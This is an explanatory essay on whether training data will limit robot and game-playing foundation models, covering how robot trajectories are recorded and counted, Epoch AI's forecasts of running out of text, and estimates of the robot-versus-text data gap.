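# Will Training Data Limit Robot and Game-Playing Foundation Models?

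## What robot and game-playing policies learn from

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands for many tasks. A game-playing foundation model turns the image on the screen into key presses and mouse movements. Each is a policy, meaning a rule that maps observations to actions. Engineers currently build these policies much like language models, by training a large network on as many varied examples as possible and then adapting it.

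The recipe's success depends on the supply of examples. Language models could train on the internet, which holds roughly 300 trillion tokens (word fragments) of usable text, according to an estimate cited in *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026). Robots have no comparable public source of data, and Potter considers where to get it a key problem for the field. Forecasters disagree about how much the supply of data will limit robots and game-playing models, partly because they define "data" and "limit" differently.

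### One towel fold

Robot data come in trajectories, which are time-ordered recordings of what an agent sensed and did during one stretch of activity, such as folding a towel. *FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up for recording one. A person moves a pair of "leader" arms by hand, and two "follower" arms copy the motion while a computer records the robot's sensors and motors. Controlling a robot remotely in this way is called teleoperation.

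Four cameras film the robot folding the towel at 30 frames a second: one from above, one from low down to capture the moment of contact, and one on each wrist. The robot logs its joints 300 times a second and runs its control loop 50 times a second. Fourteen numbers describe the posture of both arms. A dataset file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models and data, lists them for a similar two-arm robot as the waist, shoulder, elbow, forearm roll, two wrist joints and gripper of each arm. Choghari and colleagues score the task in eight stages. The robot approaches one edge of the towel, grasps it, carries it to the opposite edge and sets it down, then repeats these four stages for the second fold.

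Operators in *XRoboToolkit* (2025) needed 20 seconds on average to fold a carpet twice and pull it aside. At that length, the towel recording would hold 2,400 images and 6,000 joint readings. The FineART training data contain one 14-number state and one 14-number action per video frame, so 20 seconds of data is 600 time steps.

The action is the hard part to get. An action label records which motor command, hand motion or key press the agent made at each moment. For a two-arm robot of this kind, the label is usually 14 target positions. These differ from the measured positions whenever something resists the movement. For example, a gripper commanded to close completely will stop at the thickness of the cloth.

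Each of the 600 steps in the recording can be turned into a training example. In FineART, the input is three of the four camera images from that step, each shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, along with the 14 joint values and a line of text such as "fold the towel". The target is the next 50 actions, or 700 numbers, covering about 1.7 seconds. A single fold therefore yields close to 600 examples, but they overlap so heavily that they are far less useful than 600 different folds.

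Behaviour cloning means training a policy to predict the action that the demonstrator took. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, write the objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_{\theta}\left(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t\right)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $o_{t-T:t}$ the recent observations, $C_t$ the instruction and any other context, $a_{t:t+H}$ the chunk of actions that came next, and $\theta$ the network's adjustable weights. In words: change the weights until the actions people took become probable, given what the sensors recorded. Since there is more than one good way to fold a towel, and motor commands are continuous numbers, many recent policies approximate this with a method called flow matching. Training blends the true chunk $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$ and has the network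 predict the difference $\epsilon - A$. At run time the policy starts from pure noise and works back to a usable chunk.

When a policy learns from demonstrations of towel folding, the training objective doesn't measure whether the towel ends up folded. If the policy drifts into a position that no demonstrator visited, it has no example to follow.

### Why text labels itself and video does not

A language model's training examples need no annotator, because wherever a sentence is cut, the next word is the correct answer. Potter points out that cutting one chunk of text in different places can produce many examples. This works because the text already contains all of the behaviour to be copied, which is a sequence of words.

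Video records the results of behaviour but not the commands that produced them. Online platforms store the moves for chess, Go and StarCraft, but almost none of the huge amount of web footage of Minecraft, a game of mining and building, comes with the player's inputs. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, uses an agent that acts in Minecraft 20 times a second through mouse and keyboard. Getting one log from a tree takes 60 attack actions in a row, or three seconds of holding down a button, and the footage shows the tree breaking but not the button press. Baker and colleagues recorded contractors' key presses, trained a second network on those recordings to infer actions from the frames before and after, and used it to label about 70,000 hours of video.

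Video of people working with their hands is harder to turn into robot actions than Minecraft video is to turn into key presses. The Minecraft player pressed particular keys, and an artificial player could press the same ones. But a person folding a towel issued no robot motor commands, so even a perfect reconstruction of their ten fingers must still be translated into the motion of two grippers. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a collection of first-person video of skilled work, describes its contents as "action-free" for this reason.

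### Where the recordings come from

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, a survey of the field, arrange the sources by how easily each can grow and how directly it serves a physical robot. The two tend to pull against each other. With web video and robots' own attempts as separate entries, the list runs:

- Teleoperation captures the images, joint positions and commands of the actual robot, but often without any sense of touch for the operator to steer by, and every hour ties up a machine and a person.
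- Wearable gripper data, from people working with hand-held or worn grippers, contain the gripper's path and opening alongside a camera view, but no joint positions or motor behaviour, because no robot was present.
- First-person video, also called egocentric video, comes from a camera on the head or chest and preserves real hands doing real work, though software must reconstruct the actions and the hands often hide the point of contact.
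- Web video covers a vast range of human activity from every angle and has neither action labels nor reliable measurements of depth and force.
- Simulation gives exact positions, contacts and commands for as many attempts as the computers can run, in a world whose physics is only approximately right.
- A robot's own attempts pair real commands with real outcomes, failures included, but only for situations that its present policy gets it into.

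Each of the first four data sources is further removed from the robot than the one before. Simulation and a robot's own attempts fit this order less well, because both contain commands that a robot can execute. Ye and colleagues put autonomous attempts in the top layer with teleoperation. But a robot's attempts are useful only if its policy already partly works.

Developers freely mix these kinds of data. The training sources in *WLA³* (2026) include 675 hours from the developers' own robots, 2,110 hours from hand-held grippers, 1,818 from sensor gloves, 200 from one simulator and 30,000 from a single collection of first-person video. These sources differ so much that adding up the hours would give a large total with no clear meaning.

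### Broad training, adaptation and the robot's body

Pretraining is broad training on a large mixed dataset. Post-training then uses a smaller dataset to adapt the resulting policy to a particular task or robot. An embodied foundation policy is a large policy trained in these two stages to control a robot or a game character.

*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh et al., 2026) tested how much pretraining helps on four fiddly tasks (pulling a credit card from a wallet, sorting LEGO bricks, capping a pen and unscrewing a bottle). For each task, it compared a policy trained from scratch with one pretrained on about 3,500 hours of teleoperation and one pretrained on 7,000. More pretraining gave a better policy on every task. A forecast therefore has to count the large amount of data needed for pretraining separately from the small amount needed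 for each new job.

The embodiment is the body that a policy controls, including its joints, its hands or grippers, and the placement of its cameras. In a game, it is the view and the set of controls. Bodies differ enough to make pooling their data awkward. The household robot in *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a waist, a head and wheels besides its arms, and takes 25 control values at each step, while the towel-folding robot takes 14. A policy for one cannot control the other without some conversion.

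Still, much of what a policy learns on one robot carries over to another. Choghari and colleagues moved their policy to a robot whose arms sit side by side instead of facing each other. After training on FineART, the policy reached 26.4% success with 25 demonstrations per task on the new robot, while the same starting model without FineART reached 18.4% with 250. Both success rates are low, but the FineART policy did better with a tenth as many new demonstrations. Ai and colleagues' model folded a T-shirt on a robot that had no laundry examples in the training data, and did as well as expert operators on the operators' first try with that robot. An hour recorded on one robot is therefore worth part of an hour to another, and a count that treats it as either nothing or a full hour will be off.

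### Hours, trajectories and tokens

Dataset builders report size in three units, and no fixed rate connects them.

Trajectories vary in length. BridgeData V2, an older collection, has 60,096 trajectories averaging 7.6 seconds, for a total of 127 hours. FineART has only 40,543, but they average about two and a half minutes and total 1,718 hours. There is also no standard rule for where a trajectory ends. In *Open-TeleVision* (2024), an episode is one complete fold of a towel, whereas Xu and colleagues mix whole chores with single skills. Reported counts can differ even for the same dataset. Choghari and colleagues give 7,500 trajectories for RoboSet, while Ye and colleagues give 98,500, probably because RoboSet also contains machine replays of human demonstrations.

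Hours are steadier, and they are the best common unit available. Ye and colleagues compute them as frames divided by frame rate and count simultaneous cameras once, so a 20-second fold counts as 20 seconds however many cameras recorded it. But hours don't measure how useful the data is. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the teleoperation data people collect ends up being useful for training. When Ye and colleagues ran automatic checks on 10,208 hours from existing datasets, they excluded 1.3%. These findings are compatible because the checks detect faulty signals, such as impossible jumps in a joint, but not clumsy or redundant demonstrations.

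Tokens are the worst of the three for comparison with text, because their number depends on the software that divides motion into pieces. The simplest method gives each number in each action its own token. *OAT* (2026) notes that this can mean hundreds of tokens per chunk, and the 20-second towel fold would take 8,400 at 30 steps a second. The compression method in *FAST* (2025) needs about 30 tokens per arm for each second of motion, whatever the sampling rate, so the same fold takes about 1,200. *ActionCodec2* (2026) describes a rival tokenizer limited to eight tokens per chunk, with some loss of performance. With one-second chunks, the fold would take 160. None of these counts includes the images.

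### Four ways for data to be the limit

An input is the binding constraint on progress when spending money to get more of it helps more than spending the same amount on any other input. In this sense, "data will be binding" can mean four different things, and each would produce different evidence.

Developers may run out of new recordings. They would then have to train repeatedly on the existing ones, gaining less from each pass. By contrast, FineART's policies trained for a week on eight processors and drew about 19 million examples from 185 million frames, a tenth of one pass. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a random tenth of them may contain most of the variety, which makes this weaker evidence that data is plentiful than it seems.

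Data may instead arrive too slowly. Each new batch of recordings would still improve the policies, and developers would use it as soon as it arrived, but computers would stand idle between batches. A high price can look similar, but in that case the hours are available and developers stop buying them because the next improvement is worth less to them than it costs. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine a buyer who doubles the offer. If price was the obstacle, the hours would turn up within months, whereas a slow flow would persist because robots, operators and buildings would still take years to assemble.

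Finally, the hours of data may lack the variety or precision that the task needs. In that case, performance plateaus with more of the same data but jumps with a small amount of the right kind. Xu and colleagues saw something close to this with clothes folding. Success rose from 34% with 30 hours of demonstrations to 84% with 120, but was 82% with 160. In a separate run, they had people take over when the policy went wrong, then trained it on those corrections. Three rounds raised success from 58% to 93%. The second run started from a different and weaker policy, so it suggests but does not prove that corrections would have raised success past the plateau in the first.

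To test whether variety in the training data matters, Choghari and colleagues removed everything except picking, placing and sorting, and kept the number of training steps fixed. Average success over six tasks fell from 24.7% to 14.0%. More than two-thirds of that drop came from the towel task, where success fell from 44% to zero. The removed data included the dataset's 126 hours of textile handling, so the result mostly confirms that a robot needs training data on cloth to learn to handle cloth. The evidence that variety helps with unrelated tasks is weaker.

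Allshire and colleagues' work on folding cardboard boxes illustrates the role of precision. Their pretrained policy never succeeded. Each operator had used a different method, which makes demonstrations hard to fit, so the team collected ten more hours under a stricter procedure and reached a 24% success rate. They then collected corrections in rounds of about an hour instead of more full demonstrations.

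Compute or hardware may limit these policies before data does. Allshire and colleagues got better real-world results from the same recordings by using more compute, with larger batches and longer training. The grippers in FineART are rated for a payload of one kilogram, so they can't lift a full laundry basket, whatever data the policy is trained on.

It is harder to tell how much reliability depends on data. If each of the eight stages of a towel fold independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole fold succeeds 66% of the time; at 99% per stage, it succeeds 92% of the time. Choghari and colleagues tested two policies on a longer job, preparing breakfast, using the kind of robot that had recorded the data. Both policies completed more than half of the stages on average, but neither ever finished the job without human guidance. A policy they had adapted to the robot with side-by-side arms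 did better, completing 78% of the stages on average, but it finished the job only 28% of the time. More demonstrations might help policies finish the whole job, but so might better recovery from mistakes or a better way of planning the steps.

Evaluating a policy means running it repeatedly on a real robot and resetting the table after each run, which Allshire and colleagues describe as expensive and logistically demanding. FineART's results took 3,400 such runs. With 25 runs per task, the standard error on a success rate is still about nine percentage points, so a new dataset that improved towel folding by five points would probably go unnoticed.

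## How researchers forecast the limits of text data, and what happened

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers of language models would exhaust the stock of high-quality text before 2026. The paper came from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. As of the end of 2026, language models have improved faster in the past two years than in the two before.

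The researchers assumed that current trends would continue and that nobody would find a much better way to learn from limited data, and they called these assumptions unrealistic. They also asked some of their team how likely it was that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040, and the average answer was about 20%. So they expected good text to run out within about three years, but thought this probably wouldn't slow the field much.

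### Finding where supply and demand cross

The method is to estimate how much usable text exists, project how much the largest training runs will use, and find the year in which the second number overtakes the first. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a paper they rewrote in 2024, start with the part of the web that search engines index:

$$S(y) = P \times b \times t \times (1+g)^{\,y-y_0}$$

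Here $S(y)$ is the stock of tokens in year $y$, $P$ the number of web pages, $b$ the bytes of plain text on an average page, $t$ the tokens per byte, and $g$ the yearly growth from a starting year $y_0$. Google's index, which stands in for the whole indexed web, has about 250 billion pages. An average page has 7,000 bytes of text and a token is about four bytes, so multiplying the central values gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. The inputs are uncertain, so the researchers drew each one from a range many times. This gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that spread comes from the page count, which could be between 100 billion and 1,200 billion.

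As a check, they also estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. Summing over the years gives about 3,100 trillion, which is an upper bound because it includes text on closed platforms.

Much of the web is junk, so the researchers next estimated how much of the text was usable. In one experiment they relied on, filtering removed about 30% of a web dataset. In another, the best model was trained on only half of the text left after cleaning and removing duplicates, or a tenth of the original crawl. They estimated that 10% to 40% of the text was usable, then multiplied that amount by three to five because a model can train on the same text more than once.

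If 20% of the 510 trillion raw tokens are good enough to train on and each is used four times, both mid-range assumptions, the result is about 400 trillion "effective" tokens. Epoch AI summarises the estimate as about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. That figure includes repeated text, so the amount of distinct, good text is probably nearer 100 trillion tokens.

For demand, the authors gave equal weight to two projections. The first extends the past. Across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, training datasets grew 2.4-fold a year, and the largest had reached 10 to 15 trillion tokens. The second starts from computing power. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations, and Hoffmann and colleagues had found in 2022 that a fixed amount of compute goes furthest with about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting $N = D/20$ into the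 cost $C = 6ND$ gives

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20}{6}\,C}$$

so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for only ten times as much text.

A dataset of 10 trillion tokens that grows 2.4-fold a year passes 400 trillion in a little over four years. The full calculation likewise gives a median date of 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. A training run on all of that text would take about $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations.

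The stock of text runs out sooner if developers "overtrain", which means training a smaller model on more text than the 20-to-1 rule recommends. They often do, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta's Llama 3-70B was trained with about ten times the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters. Epoch AI calculated that training at five times the recommended ratio would use up the stock by 2027, and training at a hundred times the ratio would use it up by 2025.

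Demand is growing so fast that the size of the stock has little effect on when it runs out. Doubling the stock would delay that date by less than ten months, and a tenfold error in estimating its size would shift the date by only about two and a half years.

### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

Epoch AI attributes the revision to two findings about supply. In 2022 its researchers defined high-quality text as a roughly even mix of scraped web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers, and estimated the supply at about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text can produce better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models can be trained on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five.

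The original forecast was fairly accurate about demand. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than Epoch AI's 2022 estimate of the total stock of what it defined as high-quality text. The comparison is loose because that estimate covered only English. Still, developers seem to have run out of "high-quality" text roughly when the forecast predicted, and then found that they could keep training on text it had excluded.

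### Getting more from the same text

Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) measured how much a second or a tenth pass over the same text is worth, and Epoch AI's adjustment for reuse comes from their work. They began with the standard scaling law for a language model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the error that no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model gets more parameters, and the third shrinks as it sees more text. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to experiments. For data-constrained training, they replaced $D$ with an effective amount of data:

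$$D' = U\left[1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right]$$

$U$ is the number of distinct tokens, $R$ is the number of passes after the first, and $R^{*}$ sets how quickly repeats lose their value. (The full law discounts surplus parameters in a similar way.) With $R^{*}$ at about 15, close to the value they found, four passes are worth 3.7 times the distinct text, almost as good as having four times as much. Ten passes are worth 7.8 times the distinct text and forty passes about 15 times, and further passes can't raise this above 16 times.

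Villalobos and colleagues capped the benefit of repeating data at a factor of five, because getting close to the maximum benefit would waste a lot of compute and developers typically made only one to four passes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, note that aggressive filtering leaves so little text that developers must go over it dozens of times. They cite research in which this worked worse than training on a larger dataset of lower average quality.

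Developers can also keep the amount of text fixed and make the model bigger. This shrinks the scaling law's second term but not its third, so the gains must eventually stop. In Epoch AI's toy calculation, this approach can help as much as increasing compute up to 100-fold, split optimally between model size and data, before progress levels off.

Models could also learn more from each token. Villalobos and colleagues cited an estimate that better techniques cut the compute needed for a given performance about 2.5-fold (0.4 orders of magnitude) a year, but they did not know how much of this came from needing less data.

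Patel and Han tried to separate the contributions of data and model design. They took a public model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models using combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better model recipes.

That result suggests that data work is valuable, but less clearly that it would relieve a future shortage. The 2019 collection had only about 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, while later collections selected from scrapes of the whole web. Some of the improvement must come from having more text to choose from, and developers can expand from Reddit links to the whole web only once. Also, the largest training runs in the study used $10^{19}$ operations, a ten-millionth of $10^{26}$. Patel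 and Han suspect that large models gain less from careful filtering because they have spare capacity.

### Generating text, or paying for it

Language models can generate huge amounts of training text. According to a report cited by Villalobos and colleagues, OpenAI alone was generating about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. The usual worry about training on such text is model collapse. If each model is trained only on the previous model's output, rare facts and phrasings disappear, and the text becomes more uniform and less realistic with each generation.

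Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this collapse in 2023, but several experiments have found that mixing in human text limits the damage. The most dramatic collapses occurred in experiments that discarded the human text, which developers have no reason to do. These findings don't settle how much the synthetic text adds, and some studies found diminishing or even negative returns from repeated training on it.

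Rewriting existing text seems to be one of the better uses of synthetic data. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, describes an open recipe for a model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its developers had a language model rephrase material on mathematics and general knowledge, and training on the rephrased text worked better than repeating the originals. Patel and Han, who say the leading labs use synthetic data widely, did not test whether it can extend a dataset without making the model worse.

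Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens of private text. Adding these to a generous estimate of the indexed web would bring the total to three quadrillion and delay the shortage by about a year and a half. They doubt it would help that much in practice, because training on private messages would gravely violate privacy, much of the text is low quality, and rival companies each control part of it.

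Paying people to write general text is impractical at this scale. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, about as much as a large web crawl, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Labs instead pay for specialist material and for tasks to train on. In the July 2026 essay *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue estimates that spending with outside data vendors is about $7 billion a year and predicts that it will exceed $100 billion by 2030.

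### Practice on tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning has probably done the most to make text less of a constraint. A model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks the answer or runs the code, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model produces its own examples, so developers need problems that are hard enough to be useful and have answers that are easy to check.

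Pretraining loss makes it possible to see roughly how much this contributed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining. Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of that article, lists several models' losses beside their scores on a capability index:

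| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored 15 to 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss and scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, but lower than both reasoning models. So better pretraining helped, but the later stages of training helped more. Scores also rose from 130 to 140 across Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, though their pretraining losses were nearly equal.

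The timing also fits. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the group's own index began growing faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off. The score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models.

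This workaround has its own data limit. willdepue argues that labs are already running out of sufficiently hard tasks. The method also works best where answers are easy to check, and no program can reliably check whether an essay or a piece of legal advice is right.

### Is text running short, and has that slowed progress?

People often treat these as one question, but the evidence for them is quite different.

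The Stanford AI100 study, whose expert panel reports every five years, concluded in November 2026 that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data (Constantin 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). willdepue similarly thinks that labs are leaving the period in which compute was the only limit. Outsiders can't easily check these claims because some of the largest developers don't publish the size of their training datasets.

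*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including reinforcement learning. By a rough calculation under the 20-to-1 rule, that much compute calls for only about 18 trillion tokens. But Patel and Han say that developers overtrain frontier models by up to a factor of 100. At that upper limit, the same compute would call for ten times as many tokens, or about 180 trillion, which is more than the roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct, good text implied by Epoch AI's estimate. Whether text is scarce for these models therefore depends mostly on how far developers overtrain them.

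The most useful new evidence on the second question is OpenAI's record of pretraining progress since GPT-3.5, which Pachocki (2026) published in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The record uses log-perplexity, another name for the loss in the table above. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, this is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token. GPT-4o's log-perplexity of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40%.

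For years, log-perplexity hardly changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart. A shortage of text might have this effect. But Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as the 0.022 a year before then. This means the typical probability has risen by about 17% a year in relative terms, instead of 2%.

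Since the public web did not suddenly grow in February 2026, either OpenAI found good ways around a shortage of text, or something else had caused the flat stretch. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, favours the second explanation. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That seems plausible, though it doesn't rule out a contribution from better data.

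The measurements have weaknesses too. The test text is a small sample from OpenAI's own codebase, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the comparison. Code is also unusually easy to generate and check, so a model could improve quickly at predicting code while good text on other subjects remained scarce.

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. The term often covers data as well, so this doesn't show that data hardly mattered. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, for example, counts improvements in data quality as part of what people call algorithmic progress. Under that definition, most of the gains that Patel and Han measured would be algorithmic, including the twelvefold gain from better text.

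Independent evidence also suggests that progress is not slowing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, though the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

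Free, high-quality public text is probably running short, at least for heavily overtrained models. There is little sign that this has slowed language models overall, though they might have improved faster with more text, and the shortage may hold back progress in some subjects more than others. willdepue argues that models would be as good at accounting and many medical tasks as they are at software if developers had comparable data for them. This is a reasonable guess, but willdepue offers no experiment to support it.

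### Lessons for forecasting other data

The biggest error in the 2022 forecast was leaving out most of the web, based on a judgement about quality that later experiments overturned. Estimates for other kinds of data are likely to need a similar revision, probably upwards, because a shortage gives developers a reason to test material they had ignored. Forecasts would be better if they gave a separate total for each kind of data, with the evidence that it trains a good model, instead of classing all data as either usable or useless.

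The faster demand for data grows, the less it matters to count the stock precisely. A tenfold error in the estimated stock moves the projected date when the data runs out by about two and a half years at the 2.4-fold yearly growth of text datasets, but by more than twelve years if demand grows by 20% a year.

Many of the ways around the text limit also depended on the large stock that already existed, because repetition, filtering and rephrasing all make existing text go further. A fivefold gain on 100 trillion tokens is enormous, but robotics starts with a small collection of data, which would still be small after the same gain. Reinforcement learning required automatic checks that used few resources, and a pretrained model that could already solve some of the problems. A forecaster has to check whether those conditions hold in the new field before assuming that the same solution will work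 there.

Developers have to start paying for data around when demand overtakes the free stock. Progress doesn't stop then, and what happens next depends on the price of new data and how well substitutes work. Epoch AI could mostly leave prices out of its text forecast because the web had supplied so much text for free. If even the first hour of data must be paid for, the forecast should include prices from the start.

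## Counting the trajectory data that exist

The best-known comparison between robot data and text is the "100,000-year data gap". It comes from *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), a *Science Robotics* editorial by Ken Goldberg, a UC Berkeley roboticist and co-founder of the package-sorting company Ambi Robotics. Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data behind a large vision-language model, while the largest teleoperation dataset held about one year of recordings. Many operators and robots together had needed most of a year to produce that dataset, so Goldberg reasoned that a ChatGPT-sized robot dataset would take 100,000 years at the same rate.

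### Rebuilding the 100,000 years

Goldberg credits the conversion to a 2024 post on X by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence and doesn't show the sum, but it is easy to rebuild. At 0.75 words per token, the rate that the blog Educating Silicon uses, Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens come to about 11 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without ever sleeping would get through about 130 million words a year, according to *Training on massive amounts of text offsets lack of exposure*. So the reading time is

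$$\frac{15\times10^{12}\times 0.75}{250\times 60\times 24\times 365.25}\approx 86{,}000\ \text{years}$$

The editorial's figure includes images as well as text, while in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) Goldberg describes it as text alone. The difference hardly matters because the figure is rounded to the nearest power of ten.

The figure of one year of robot data went out of date much faster. Two months after the editorial, Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours (31 years) of manipulation data, with over 10,000 hours added each week. Not all of this is teleoperation, because the company also collects data with devices other than robots. Ten thousand hours a week is about 59 years of data per year. At that pace, one company would need about 1,700 years to collect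 100,000 years of data, or about 11 years if the pace doubled every year.

Half of the data in the 11-year case would arrive in the final year, so the answer depends almost entirely on whether the doubling lasts. It is too early to tell. Generalist AI's *GEN-1* gave the total as half a million hours in April 2026, five months after the first figure. By then, the total would have been about 490,000 hours at a constant 10,000 hours a week, or about 520,000 at a pace that doubled yearly, and both round to half a million.

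### What is a second of robot data worth?

Reading time is a strange unit for comparing robot data with text, because it depends on how fast people read and not on anything about robots. A person reading 250 words a minute takes in 5.6 tokens a second, so Goldberg's comparison implicitly treats each second of robot data as worth 5.6 tokens of text.

Other published conversions work the same way with different rates. If a second of robot data is worth $r$ tokens, then matching $N$ tokens of text takes

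$$Y = \frac{N}{r \times 31{,}557{,}600}$$

years of continuous recording, where the large number is the seconds in a year.

In It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, the roboticist Chris Paxton counts one useful token per frame at ten frames a second. Each image contains far more tokens, but Paxton assumes that most are redundant because so little changes between frames. At that rate, one robot would take about 6,300 years to match the 2 trillion tokens used to train Llama 2. No robot gathers useful data every second, so Paxton multiplies by ten and rounds up to 70,000 years. Using 1,000 robots, and assuming that simulation and human video each cut the requirement tenfold, reduces the time to 0.7 years. Paxton acknowledges that the two reductions multiply only if simulation and human video provide different information.

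Nathan Lambert's *A realistic path to robotic foundation models*, published on Interconnects, puts a trillion tokens at about 40,000 robot-years, assuming 50 samples a second and one token per sample. Those assumptions actually give 634 robot-years. Mistaking the seconds for minutes would give roughly the larger figure.

Applying each rate to the same 15 trillion tokens shows how much the choice of rate matters. The three rows based on robot signals use the towel-folding robot's 14 action values and four cameras, and the last assumes 200 tokens per image.

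| Basis for the rate | Tokens per second | Years of robot data to match 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| It Can Think, allowing for wasted time | 0.9 | 525,000 |
| Human reading speed | 5.6 | 86,000 |
| It Can Think, before that allowance | 10 | 48,000 |
| Interconnects, with the arithmetic corrected | 50 | 9,500 |
| Compressed actions for two arms | 60 | 7,900 |
| One token per action value, 30 times a second | 420 | 1,100 |
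| Every image from four cameras | 24,000 | 20 |

The gap reverses when the data are measured in bytes. Fifteen trillion tokens of text take up about 60 terabytes, whereas Generalist AI says it has processed dozens of petabytes, hundreds of times more. The extra bytes don't give the company hundreds of times more to learn from. Wing VC's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* calls robot data "byte-dense but signal-sparse", because a second of a gripper slowly approaching a cup holds less information than 30 tokens of text.

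This is why informed people can give very different estimates of the gap. MIT (2025), announcing a talk by Goldberg, called it a factor of 100,000. Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence, quoted by Wing VC, put the difference between the company's data and the datasets used for multimodal training at one to two orders of magnitude. *Five Orders of Magnitude on Purpose* (2026), a blog post, argues for five or more, but only when comparing the meaning in text with the "effective" supervision in robot data.

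Goldberg also compares two training sets, not all the data of each kind that exists. Reading the roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable public text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated would take 1.7 million years. None of these figures measures how much an hour of data improves a policy.

### How much people have recorded

Open datasets recorded on robots are growing quickly but started out tiny. DROID, a leading collection in 2024, has 350 hours from more than 500 scenes. AgiBot World reached about 3,000 hours in 2025. In June 2026, Allshire and colleagues released ABC-130K, which has more than 3,500 hours. The largest by hours is now probably AIRoA MoMa 5k, released in November. *AIRoA MoMa* (2026) describes 5,025 hours from 44 robots that drive around and handle objects at five sites.

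The real-robot datasets for which Ye and colleagues list hours total about 15,600 hours, and AIRoA MoMa 5k raises this to 20,600. Some large collections report only the number of trajectories. Open X-Embodiment, for example, has 2.4 million trajectories from many laboratories and 22 types of robot, but gives no total in hours. Allowing for these collections, there are perhaps 25,000 hours of openly available real-robot data, equal to just under three years of continuous recording.

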